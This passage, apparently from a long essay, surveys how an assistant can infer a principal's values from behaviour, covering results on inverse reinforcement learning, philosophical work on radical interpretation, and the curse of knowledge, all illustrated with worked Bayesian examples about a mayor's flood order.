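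The measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the mayor's behaviour already contains her policy, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as an instruction to pick the action with the highest reward, so they are about as simple as any pair that fits.

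Reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so the cruel mayor is about as simple as the kind one. This holds whichever pair is true and doesn't depend on facts about human psychology.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A true account of a person has to record where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would need to include such differences.

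The observer can't tell from the policy alone which of the mayor's actions are mistakes, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. An observer who splits the mayor's behaviour into aims and errors therefore adds information that comes partly from the observer's own culture and history.

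The conjecture is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If it were false, the true pair would be as simple as the degenerate pairs rather than more complex, so a preference for simplicity still wouldn't identify it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Counting the program's running time leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, because it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate pairs, because an observer could use one for half of all situations and another for the rest. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but to do that deliberately they would already have to know the true pair.

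In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), three reviewers reacted quite differently to a draft. One rated it excellent and saw it as a reason to study human irrationality in more detail. Another objected that the result about regret added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already proved, and that the draft had not justified its formal assumption about the complexity of the true pair. The authors' reply about complexity persuaded this reviewer to raise the score, but did not resolve the complaint about novelty. The current version replaces the formal assumption with the conjecture.

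The remaining reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without experiments on them, and said that existing methods perform well enough even though they can't guarantee finding the true reward function. That defence is fair only if the purpose is to copy an expert.

Evidence other than behaviour might reveal more about what a principal values. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, and he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

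If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. The observer would still have to be sure that a variable labelled as the probability of winning represents that probability. If Alice were human, the observer would have to find the equivalent of that variable in her brain.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

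Observers who can't look inside the principal have to assume a behavioural model to infer values from behaviour. That model may be wrong about the principal, a problem called *misspecification*. Every model that researchers use is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines when an observer's model of a principal's behaviour is robust to misspecification. The principal's true reward function produces her policy through some process g. The observer sees the policy, assumes a different process f, and finds a reward function that would have produced the same policy through f. His model f is robust if the reward function he finds is always close to the true one.

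Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank all possible policies, because similar reward values don't always mean similar preferences. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the values greatly but leaves the preferences the same, and two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs have nearly the same values but imply opposite preferences. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are reversed, and a value near 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

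They found the exact conditions under which the noisy-choice model is safe. It is safe for a principal who departs from the model if her behaviour still looks like noisy choice for a slightly different reward function. A mayor whose orders give the market a little more weight than she would on reflection might meet this condition.

Under the model, an observer who knows the whole policy can also rank rewards correctly despite any error about β, the number that sets how closely choices follow value. The wrong β makes every inferred reward too large or too small by the same factor, which doesn't change their order.

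Other errors are much more dangerous, including small errors in the policy itself, which an observer should expect if he estimates it from a limited number of decisions. Suppose one mayor values closing the east gate at 100.01 and the west gate at 100, and another has these values the other way round. With β = 1, the first chooses the east gate 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so their behaviour differs by half a percentage point even though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate proved that every behavioural model that varies continuously with the rewards has this weakness.

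In this example, an observer who gets the preference backwards does the mayor little harm, because each wrong choice leaves her only 0.01 worse off on a scale where β is 1. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a total error because it doesn't account for the size of the stakes. But if her choices are nearly random because she is careless (a very low β), the same half a percentage point could reflect a strong preference.

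Another result concerns the discount factor, the number by which someone multiplies the value of a reward for each step she has to wait. Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop in a town on the way, and we change her reward function, whatever it is, by adding 90 for entering the town and subtracting 100 for leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so the changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same. If it is 0.95, the loss counts as 95, and stopping in the town is worth 5 less than before. With 9,000 and 10,000 in place of 90 and 100, it would be worth 500 less, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

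An observer who wrongly assumes that a principal's discount rate is 0.95 can't tell whether her reward function includes certain changes, because she behaves the same way with or without them. He will infer the same reward function in both cases, and it can't be close to both of the true ones. Skalse and Abate proved that this happens with any error in the discount rate, however small, under all three standard behavioural models. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably, so some error is almost certain.

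The same is true of errors about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate imagine someone moving on a slippery grid, where trying to step right takes her right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could assign 1 to each of these moves. Another could assign −1 to the straight move and 2 to each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If leftward moves get the same values with opposite signs, the two functions lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where people go exactly where they intend, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

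An assistant who assumes the mayor plans with his map is in a similar position if she has a different picture of where the water goes.

All these negative results concern the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to make a model count as fragile, even if the inference would work for nearly every reward function that anyone has. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest avoiding some of the problem by limiting which reward functions are considered. The traveller's huge bonus and penalty for visiting a town would be obvious ones to exclude. The inference then depends on the true reward function being among those the observer has kept.

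### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too began with a worst case. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they showed how to construct a person who differs only slightly from the observer's model, but for whom the observer would infer a badly wrong reward function.

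Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her reward function favours numbers near 0, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The observer records a single choice, which falls in that interval, and concludes that she likes high numbers. Because the interval is so narrow, his model predicts her overall behaviour almost exactly. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the person's biases would have to coincide with precisely the actions that the observer recorded.

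They then looked for conditions that rule out such cases. The main one, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that each action become steadily more likely and then steadily less likely as a reward parameter increases, with at most one peak. If raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla popular again. Under this condition,

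expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the likelihood of each action peaks. Halving the model's error halves the maximum error in the inferred values.

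Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem that violates this natural-sounding condition. On a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move if the unknown reward is low or high, but not if it is in between. Skalse and Abate criticise the condition as opaque. They also object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by their raw numbers and assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

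The guarantee can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest model error that a wrong discount rate can cause. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 3, and a true discount factor of 0.97 that the observer takes to be 0.98, the formula gives a limit of 500. In their grid experiments, the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error can't exceed 9. Unless c is very large, the theorem therefore gives no useful limit on the reward error from that mistake, and the case for optimism depends on the experiments.

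Those experiments used two kinds of task. In the first, a simulated person crosses a small grid towards a goal whose value the observer doesn't know. She can settle for a smaller reward on the way, and she gets trapped if she slips into lava. Hong and colleagues made her underestimate the risk of slipping, or care too little about later rewards, while the observer assumed she had neither bias. On all three grids they tried, when the observer's model of her was slightly wrong, the inferred value of the goal was also only slightly wrong.

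The second task was Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Besides using simulated players, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate their combined flying. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were near-perfect pilots would put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers blended more of the human behaviour into the observer's model, the estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sign of a sudden large error.

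These findings don't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems. In each experiment the observer had to find one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a pad. The troublesome pairs of reward functions require several rewards that can offset one another, as the bonus for entering the town offsets the penalty for leaving it. This can't happen when there is only one number to find, but a mayor's values probably can't be reduced to one number. In the human experiment, the researchers also improved the observer's model by mixing in the behaviour he was trying to explain, which an ordinary observer can't do.

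The proof therefore shows that nobody can infer values from behaviour without assuming something about how the person plans, but the inference may still work under the assumptions people ordinarily make. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions that observation alone cannot supply about what counts as a value or a mistake. People who shared a wrong assumption would agree too, so whether these assumptions are good enough in practice has to be tested on real people whose goals are known independently, as the position of the landing pad was.

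## What may an interpreter assume about another mind?

Philosophers tried to state the assumptions people make about one another's minds long before anyone proved that a machine would need them. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) sets out the problem using a man called Karl. An interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the charge of each particle in his body, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. The interpreter must work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

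This interpreter knows more than the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who knows only what a person would do. The interpreter still needs principles that connect physical facts with mental ones, because a list of particles doesn't include desires. Lewis took his principles from the common-sense platitudes people use to understand one another. He wanted to know what makes it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and wasn't proposing a practical method. He pointed out that a real observer has all the interpreter's problems and more.

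Donald Davidson approached the problem through language in his 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne compares Davidson's interpreter to a scientist who arrives in a completely unfamiliar country and hears someone say "es regnet" while it is raining. If someone else says it on a dry day, either the words don't mean that it is raining or the speaker is wrong about the weather. The interpreter can't work out what people mean without assuming something about what they believe.

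### Charity and humanity

Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, an interpreter assumes that other people are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding Karl, the person being interpreted, "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

For the mayor's assistant, the two parts of this principle conflict. If his map is accurate and the mayor believes what is true, she knows that closing the east gate will flood the hospital. If she also wants what is good, she would not order it. So he can't assume she has both the knowledge and good intentions unless she has a reason he hasn't thought of, such as the school. Charity allows for occasional errors because it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. But if he only tries to keep the number of errors low, he has no reason to suppose that she is wrong about the water rather than about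 where the hospital is.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected to charity on different grounds. He argued that if interpretation were charitable by nature, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world would not arise, a result he thought absurd.

Richard Grandy, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), proposed the *principle of humanity* instead. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett words it (quoted in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*), the interpreter attributes the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". The assistant should therefore ask what he would believe if he had spent the evening where the mayor did. He knows about the hospital only because someone showed him the map, so he should expect that she doesn't know about it unless she has seen the map too, for instance because it hangs above her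 desk.

Humanity allows for ignorance because it links beliefs to the evidence a person has had, whereas charity links them directly to the facts. In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) similarly concludes from the history of these principles that interpreters make most sense of people by taking them to believe *well*, which isn't always the same as believing truly. In his example, a traveller could learn train times from the station's timetable boards or by listening in on the staff. The boards are the better source, even if they are sometimes wrong and the staff sometimes right, so other things being equal, the traveller is more likely to believe the boards. Likewise, if the mayor normally relies on her engineers' reports, the assistant should expect her to believe tonight's report, including any mistake in it.

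The two principles may agree when an interpreter knows very little. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, treats charity as a special case of the rule that translators should attribute beliefs and practices they can explain. He argues that a suitable version of charity leads to the same interpretations as this rule early in the study of a society. As translators learn more, they may find a false belief easier to explain than a true one.

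### Lewis's charity and rationalization

Lewis kept the name "charity", but his improved version is closer to humanity. It requires a common method of learning from evidence, M, and a common set of basic values, V, such that approximately:

M(our evidence) = our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

The interpreter should even attribute to Karl the errors that the interpreter would have made with Karl's evidence and training. The match between them is only approximate because training also affects a person's method of reasoning (M) and basic values (V). For example, Karl may or may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisations, or to like raw eel.

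The second line separates the mayor's terminal goals from her instrumental ones. She and her assistant may both want the patients safe, but she wants the east gate closed and he wants it open because they disagree about where the water will go. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this makes the interpreter's own values the standard for everyone else's. He replied that it would hardly be better to use values the interpreter doesn't hold.

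Lewis's *Rationalization Principle* connects these beliefs and desires to behaviour. When Karl raises his arm, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that made raising it a good idea. More precisely, Karl's action should have the highest expected utility of anything he could have done, where utility measures how much he desires an outcome.

Together, the two principles exclude most explanations Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves open. A mayor who always picks the worse option, or gives the same orders no matter what she wants, fails rationalization because she has no good reason for what she does. A mayor who wanted exactly what she did, including the flood, passes rationalization but fails charity because her basic values are too far from the interpreter's. A mayor who thinks the water will run into empty fields passes both.

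The strict form of rationalization excludes too much, however, because it also rules out a mayor who says "east" when she means "west". Lewis later required much less. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) collects passages in which Lewis credits people with only a "modicum of rationality" and treats decision theory as an ideal that they roughly approximate.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's approach began with prediction. Someone playing a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its physical make-up, or from how its designers meant it to work, but Byrne explains that such machines are too complicated for either method to be much use. The player does better to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent with beliefs and desires, and may say that it thinks it ought to get its queen out early. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. By 1979 he was claiming that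 to believe something just *is* to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, where the most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

The assistant can check the stance by showing the mayor the map. If she means well and doesn't know about the hospital, he should expect her to cancel the order as soon as she sees the map, but she won't cancel it if she wants the hospital flooded.

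But predictive success can't help us choose between interpretations that make all the same predictions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's do. Dennett's interpreter avoids the problem by using ordinary human methods of interpretation, whatever those are. Byrne calls her the Homely Interpreter, who notices everything and never misapplies our unspoken rules. Byrne takes Dennett to hold that people must have exactly the beliefs and desires she judges them to have. Even if that is right, an assistant who has heard only one order, during a storm, can still be badly wrong about the mayor.

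### Do the constraints leave only one answer?

Lewis hoped that at most one interpretation could satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He offered no proof, and said that if anyone found two, it would only show there were more constraints to find.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that this hope is misplaced. They examine representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, an interpreter can derive probabilities and utilities that account for them. Lewis and Davidson relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which preferences determine only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility, so an interpreter can raise one and lower the other.

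Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla who considers two combinations. In one, she has a successful career and it snows in London that December. In the other, she has the same career and it snows in Copenhagen that December. Surely she thinks one is more likely than the other, but an interpreter may not be able to tell which from her preferences. The table gives invented numbers, on a scale where anything bound to be true has a utility of 0.

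| Career and snow in | First interpretation | Second interpretation | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Probability 0.2, utility 2 | Probability 0.4, utility 1 | 0.4 |
| Copenhagen | Probability 0.25, utility 1 | Probability 0.375, utility 0.67 | 0.25 |

Karla prefers the London combination under both interpretations, but she thinks it less likely than the Copenhagen one under the first and more likely under the second. To get the second interpretation, the interpreter takes everything Karla has a preference about, multiplies its probability by 1 + u/2, where u is its original utility, and divides its utility by the same amount. This leaves all her preferences unchanged as long as every original utility is above −2. The two Harolds who walked to the library showed this trade-off between probability and utility for one action, and here it affects all of Karla's preferences.

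Other theorems do produce a single set of probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each assumes too much. Leonard Savage's requires people to have preferences about impossible acts. For example, someone who thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity must have an attitude to an act that has the same outcome whether or not the meteorite strikes. James Joyce's adds facts about which things a person considers more likely, but those are facts the interpreter is supposed to discover. Richard Bradley's adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she prefers.

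These are objections to a theory on which physical facts determine everything about the mind, and some matter less in practice. The mayor's assistant speaks her language and can ask which gate she thinks is safer, though he must assume she answers honestly. The objection to Jeffrey's theory matters more to him, because it shows that even if the mayor were perfectly rational, her choices could fit more than one set of beliefs.

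Elliott defends Lewis by arguing that critics have concentrated on the 1974 paper, which Lewis later called "too behaviouristic". He thinks a common mistake is to treat charity and rationalization as separate tests, one comparing Karl's beliefs with his evidence and the other comparing his actions with his beliefs and desires. Lewis's later work also considers what Karl *would* do if he received different evidence. Someone can be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because he would run if he did. So how the mayor would react to the map is part of what makes her well-meaning or hostile tonight, even if nobody ever shows it to her.

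Another objection is that the interpreter can't apply charity until he knows how Karl's evidence looks to Karl, which may depend on what Karl already believes. Elliott replies that the interpreter can settle these questions together, by looking for the combination of experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions that best fits both what reaches Karl's senses and what Karl does. Someone's actions alone can't rule out the interpretation that she is always certain she can do only the one thing she in fact does, since each action would then be the best of the options she believes she has. But hardly anyone with a normal life and reasonable starting assumptions would come to believe this.

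Elliott's replies remove several misunderstandings, but they don't show that rationality alone yields a single answer, and Lewis didn't think it did. He expected the principles that match mental states to their causes and effects to "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly". He therefore added what he called principles of humanity, which limit what people can intelligibly believe or want. In his example, nobody could intelligibly have a basic craving for a saucer of mud. He only sketched these principles, though they are the part of his theory that matters most to an observer of the mayor.

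### Borrowing the assumptions people already share

Stuart Armstrong thinks nobody needs to work out these assumptions from first principles. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he returns to Alice, who calls Bob's bet either because she wants his money or because she wants to please him by losing. He agrees that in practice we could soon tell which by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. The theorem still allows for an Alice who loves Bob yet behaves in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, but we ignore that possibility because she doesn't fit our idea of a human being.

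Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" because people mostly agree when they interpret one another. He proposes extracting the normative assumptions people already use and giving them to a machine, which could then interpret anyone. He argues that learning one person's values directly would not help the machine interpret anyone else.

Some commenters on the essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that the assumptions are also in people's heads, so a machine would have to infer them too, which is no easier than inferring preferences. Armstrong agreed but thought both were possible if researchers looked inside the brain for the mental models people use and the outcomes those models label as better or worse. The commenter called this the most promising approach to value learning but doubted that neuroscience would be ready within ten years. The approach would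 also need a way to tell a person's own labels from those in their model of someone else. If the assistant imagines how a hostile mayor thinks, his own brain labels a flooded hospital as a success, even though he doesn't want one.

Shared assumptions may also be wrong, and a machine that copied our methods perfectly would copy our mistakes about one another. The same commenter rejected any machine that would attribute values to someone just because he currently thought she had them, since he might have bad information or confused ideas.

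People also don't all share the same assumptions. The ways they explain one another's behaviour have changed over history, and the experiments on the "true self" suggest that they also vary with politics. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson similarly argue that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence will interpret Karla in three different ways. Someone would have to decide whose assumptions the machine should learn, which is the kind of normative choice Armstrong hoped to avoid making from scratch.

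Unusual principals are even harder to interpret. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares Karl, the person being interpreted, to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain electronic state means that register 17 holds a particular number. In the faulty one, that state no longer has its usual effects, but Lewis thinks it still means the same thing. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in other people, even if nothing he does suggests it.

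An interpreter who knows every physical fact can compare Karl's brain with other people's. An assistant has only behaviour to go on, and it may mislead him. If the mayor laughs because a flood frightens her, he may think she is enjoying it. When the principal is a city council, there is no single brain to examine, and an order may be a compromise that none of the council's members wanted.

### Presuming that the principal is good

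An interpreter can follow the principle of humanity without assuming that the mayor is good. Cruelty is easier to understand than a craving for mud, and many people have been cruel. Assuming that she wants what the assistant thinks she should want goes further. Readers make this assumption about most characters, and Davidson's phrase about a lover of the good suggests it.

This assumption is most useful when there is little evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the mayor has seen the map, whatever her aims are. A hostile mayor who has seen it always orders the east gate closed, while a well-meaning one who has seen it does so 1% of the time, for reasons the assistant can't see. If the mayor hasn't seen the map, she picks one of the two gates to close at random.

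If the assistant initially considers the mayor equally likely to be hostile or well-meaning, her order should make him 75% sure that she is hostile. He will learn almost nothing about whether she has seen the map. If he instead starts by assuming that one mayor in a thousand is hostile, the probability that she is hostile rises only to 0.3%, and he should be 98% sure that she hasn't seen the map. Presuming that she means well lets him infer from her order what she knows, and he can then show her the map.

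Evidence can also overturn the presumption. Suppose he shows her the map, and in the next storm she again orders a gate closed even though closing it will flood an occupied building. With the same figures, the probability that she is hostile rises to 23%, and to 97% if she does the same in another storm.

If he had been *certain* that she was good, the probability that she wasn't would have started at zero and stayed there. He would have had to explain every flooded building by a slip or a secret reason, and would have grown more confident in these excuses as the floods continued. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a related criticism of Lewis, arguing that on one reading of his principles, "any and all instances of Karl's behavior" would trivially confirm them. Lewis has an answer, since he later described the principles of humanity as presumptions that evidence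 can defeat. An assistant who is certain cannot give that answer, and a hostile mayor who knew he was certain could get him to close any gate she liked.

The assistant's certainty also does harm when the mayor isn't hostile. She may care about the patients but give more weight than he does to the market and the people who live off it. If he is sure she shares his priorities, he will assume she has missed something whenever they disagree, and will keep bringing her maps she has already read. He has good reason to be nearly certain that she doesn't want the patients to drown, because very few people would, but much less reason to assume she would weigh their safety against the market exactly as he does.

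## What goes wrong when the observer assumes the principal knows what it knows?

The assistant can judge the mayor's character fairly and still misread her order, because he has seen the map and she may not have. The more certain he is that she has seen it too, the more badly he may misread the order.

### From assumed knowledge to suspected malice

Suppose the assistant is initially 95% sure that the mayor is protective, meaning she wants the patients safe, and 5% sure that she is hostile. An informed mayor knows that closing the east gate floods the hospital. An uninformed mayor is equally likely to close either gate because she doesn't know this. The table gives invented probabilities that each kind of mayor orders the east gate closed.

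| | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Hostile | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The 0.02 allows for slips and for good reasons the assistant can't see.

If he is certain that she knew, only the "informed" column matters, and Bayes' rule gives:

protective: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

hostile: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

probability that she is hostile: 0.045 / (0.019 + 0.045) ≈ 0.70

A single order has taken him from 5% to 70%. If he thinks there is an even chance that she knew, he averages the two columns, which gives 0.26 for a protective mayor and 0.7 for a hostile one:

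protective: 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.247

hostile: 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035

probability that she is hostile: 0.035 / (0.247 + 0.035) ≈ 0.12

If he is certain that she did not know, he expects both kinds of mayor to give the order half the time, so the order is no evidence about her aims and the probability stays at 0.05.

A little doubt about whether the mayor knew greatly reduces the probability that she is hostile. That probability is 0.70 if the assistant is certain she knew, but 0.40 if he is only 90% sure. He would have to be about 95% sure before hostility became the more likely explanation. A protective mayor is 25 times as likely to give the order if she is uninformed, so even a small chance that she didn't know accounts for much of the probability that a protective mayor would say "east".

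If he is instead certain that she is protective, the order again suggests that she didn't know. Starting with even odds that she knew, he compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an uninformed mayor with 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for an informed one. The probability that she didn't know is 0.25 / 0.26, or about 0.96. If he keeps the 5% chance that she is hostile, that probability is still 0.89.

These figures assume that a hostile mayor is no more likely than a protective one to have seen the map. Someone planning to flood a hospital might well study the map first. But if a hostile mayor were certain to have seen it, and a protective one still had an even chance of having seen it, the probability of hostility would rise only from 0.12 to 0.15.

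The assistant therefore needs separate evidence about what she knows. He can find out whether anyone took the map to her office or whether the engineers phoned.

### What the mayor may be missing

A principal may never have encountered a fact that the observer knows. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe someone who travels to a café that has closed. An observer who assumes she has full information will conclude that she wanted something else, such as a walk. They also describe a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. An observer who assumes she knows the drug doesn't work rules out the first explanation.

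The mayor's information may also be out of date. If the council dug a new channel last year, she may have carefully studied a map that doesn't show it. Outdated information is harder to notice than ignorance, because she will be confident and can say where she learned it. People also forget what they once knew. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, and a program that infers her goals from her key-presses might treat resetting them as one of her goals.

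She may not know about every option. If a third gate would send the water into empty fields and nobody has told her it exists, her order shows at most that she would rather close the east gate than the west one. Similarly, an observer who wrongly thinks someone can do something may infer that she cares a lot about not doing it.

Sometimes the principal has all the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. The mayor may know that closing the east gate floods Mill Lane, and know that the hospital is on Mill Lane, without having connected the two facts during the storm. An assistant who only checks which documents she has read will assume she knows that closing the gate would flood the hospital.

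Finally, the mayor may use words without making the distinctions her assistant makes. His map may show an inner and an outer east gate, while she has only heard of "the east gate". She wasn't choosing between them when she gave her order, so he shouldn't infer that she prefers whichever one his map labels "east". Requests to language models can contain any of these gaps.

An observer can make these mistakes and still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the system will wrongly expect her to ignore it.

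Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation in which the observer could be wrong about how a person plans, rather than about what she knows. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One observer assumed that she planned rationally apart from random slips, and after six days of waiting was very confident that she didn't care about the task. Another observer allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and never became confident that she didn't care. The assistant who allows a 10% chance that the mayor is uninformed protects himself in much the same way.

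### When the principal knows more

The principal may also know more than the observer thinks. Steinhardt and Evans point out that in this case, a plan that looks irrational to the observer may be the best one available. If the mayor is protecting the school where the patients are now sheltering, her order is sound, but it looks foolish or cruel to an assistant who knows only the map.

Suppose he is certain that she has seen the map, the assumption that gave 0.70. He now allows a 10% chance that the hospital is empty and that she knows it. If it is empty, a protective mayor orders the east gate closed 90% of the time, to save the school, and a hostile one does so 10% of the time. If the hospital is not empty, the probabilities in the "informed" column still apply.

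protective: 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.103

hostile: 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.041

probability that she is hostile: 0.041 / (0.103 + 0.041) ≈ 0.29

The order should also raise his estimate of the probability that the hospital is empty from 10% to about 60%. When a principal may be better informed, a surprising instruction is evidence about the world as well as about her. In practice, the assistant will rarely be able to list the possibilities this neatly in advance.

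### Do people overestimate what others know?

The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they judge what a less informed person thinks. The classic demonstration comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), in which 51 business students read reports on eight real companies, written at the start of 1980, and predicted each company's earnings for that year. Other students later saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and estimated the first group's average prediction. This second group earned money for accuracy, so they had a reason to ignore the actual earnings, which the first group had not seen.

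Camerer and colleagues described the resulting estimates with a simple formula:

estimate of the others' prediction = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the others' real prediction

The informed person completely ignores her extra knowledge if w is 0 and assumes that everyone else has it if w is 1. The students fell in between. Telling them the right answer after each guess made no difference. Two other groups who did the task without seeing the actual earnings did not show this bias, which suggests that the extra knowledge caused it.

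Diamond Shamrock's report shows how this might happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and it reported that an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. That remark stands out only to someone who already knows the result it explains, which is that the company went on to earn $3.66. Such a reader can easily suppose that any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back. Similarly, once the assistant has read the map, every remark the mayor has made about the river may sound like a sign that she knew.

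Camerer and colleagues also had two groups of nine students trade assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. Trading cut the bias by roughly half, apparently in part because the less biased students traded slightly more. The assistant has no market to reduce his bias. If the evidence supports even odds that the mayor knew, and his own certainty about the water has a weight of w = 0.5 in his estimate (an invented figure), he will think it 75% likely that she knew. The probability that she is hostile then rises from 12% to 23%. With w = 0.2, it would be 16%.

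Someone who judges a decision afterwards may also know its outcome, which the decision-maker didn't. Camerer and colleagues expected people to judge sound decisions too harshly when they turn out badly, and mentioned investigations of disasters such as the Challenger explosion. People investigating after the hospital has flooded will find it even harder than the assistant does to imagine not knowing what they know.

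Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, tested the effect on a story closer to the mayor's, which Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) describe in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves. Her sister Denise moves it to another box and rearranges the boxes, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look in each box first. Those who knew the violin was in the red box gave that box an average of 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved the violin. Knowing that the violin was in a purple box elsewhere had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that people's own knowledge distorts their judgement when it points to something the other person might plausibly do.

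The original study had only about 50 people in each group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated it seven times with 3,074 participants and found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations, less than half of the original 0.47. In their largest experiment, the two averages were 22% and 17%. By their criterion, this counts as a failure to replicate, because the original study would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect this small. They also doubt that the task measures the curse of knowledge cleanly. In two of the experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple box gave the *red* box a higher rating than people who knew nothing, which the theory doesn't explain.

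This is good evidence that adults rarely make large errors when a story tells them what someone has missed. It is weaker evidence about the mayor's assistant, because everyone in the violin study read that Vicki had left the room. Nobody has told the assistant what the mayor has seen, so he has to judge for himself whether she is informed, and the study didn't test how well people do that.

The bias seems to run in one direction. Birch and Bloom's *Children Are Cursed* reported that three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when the children knew more. So an observer who overlooks a principal's superior knowledge has probably failed to consider that there is something he doesn't know, rather than projected his own knowledge onto her.

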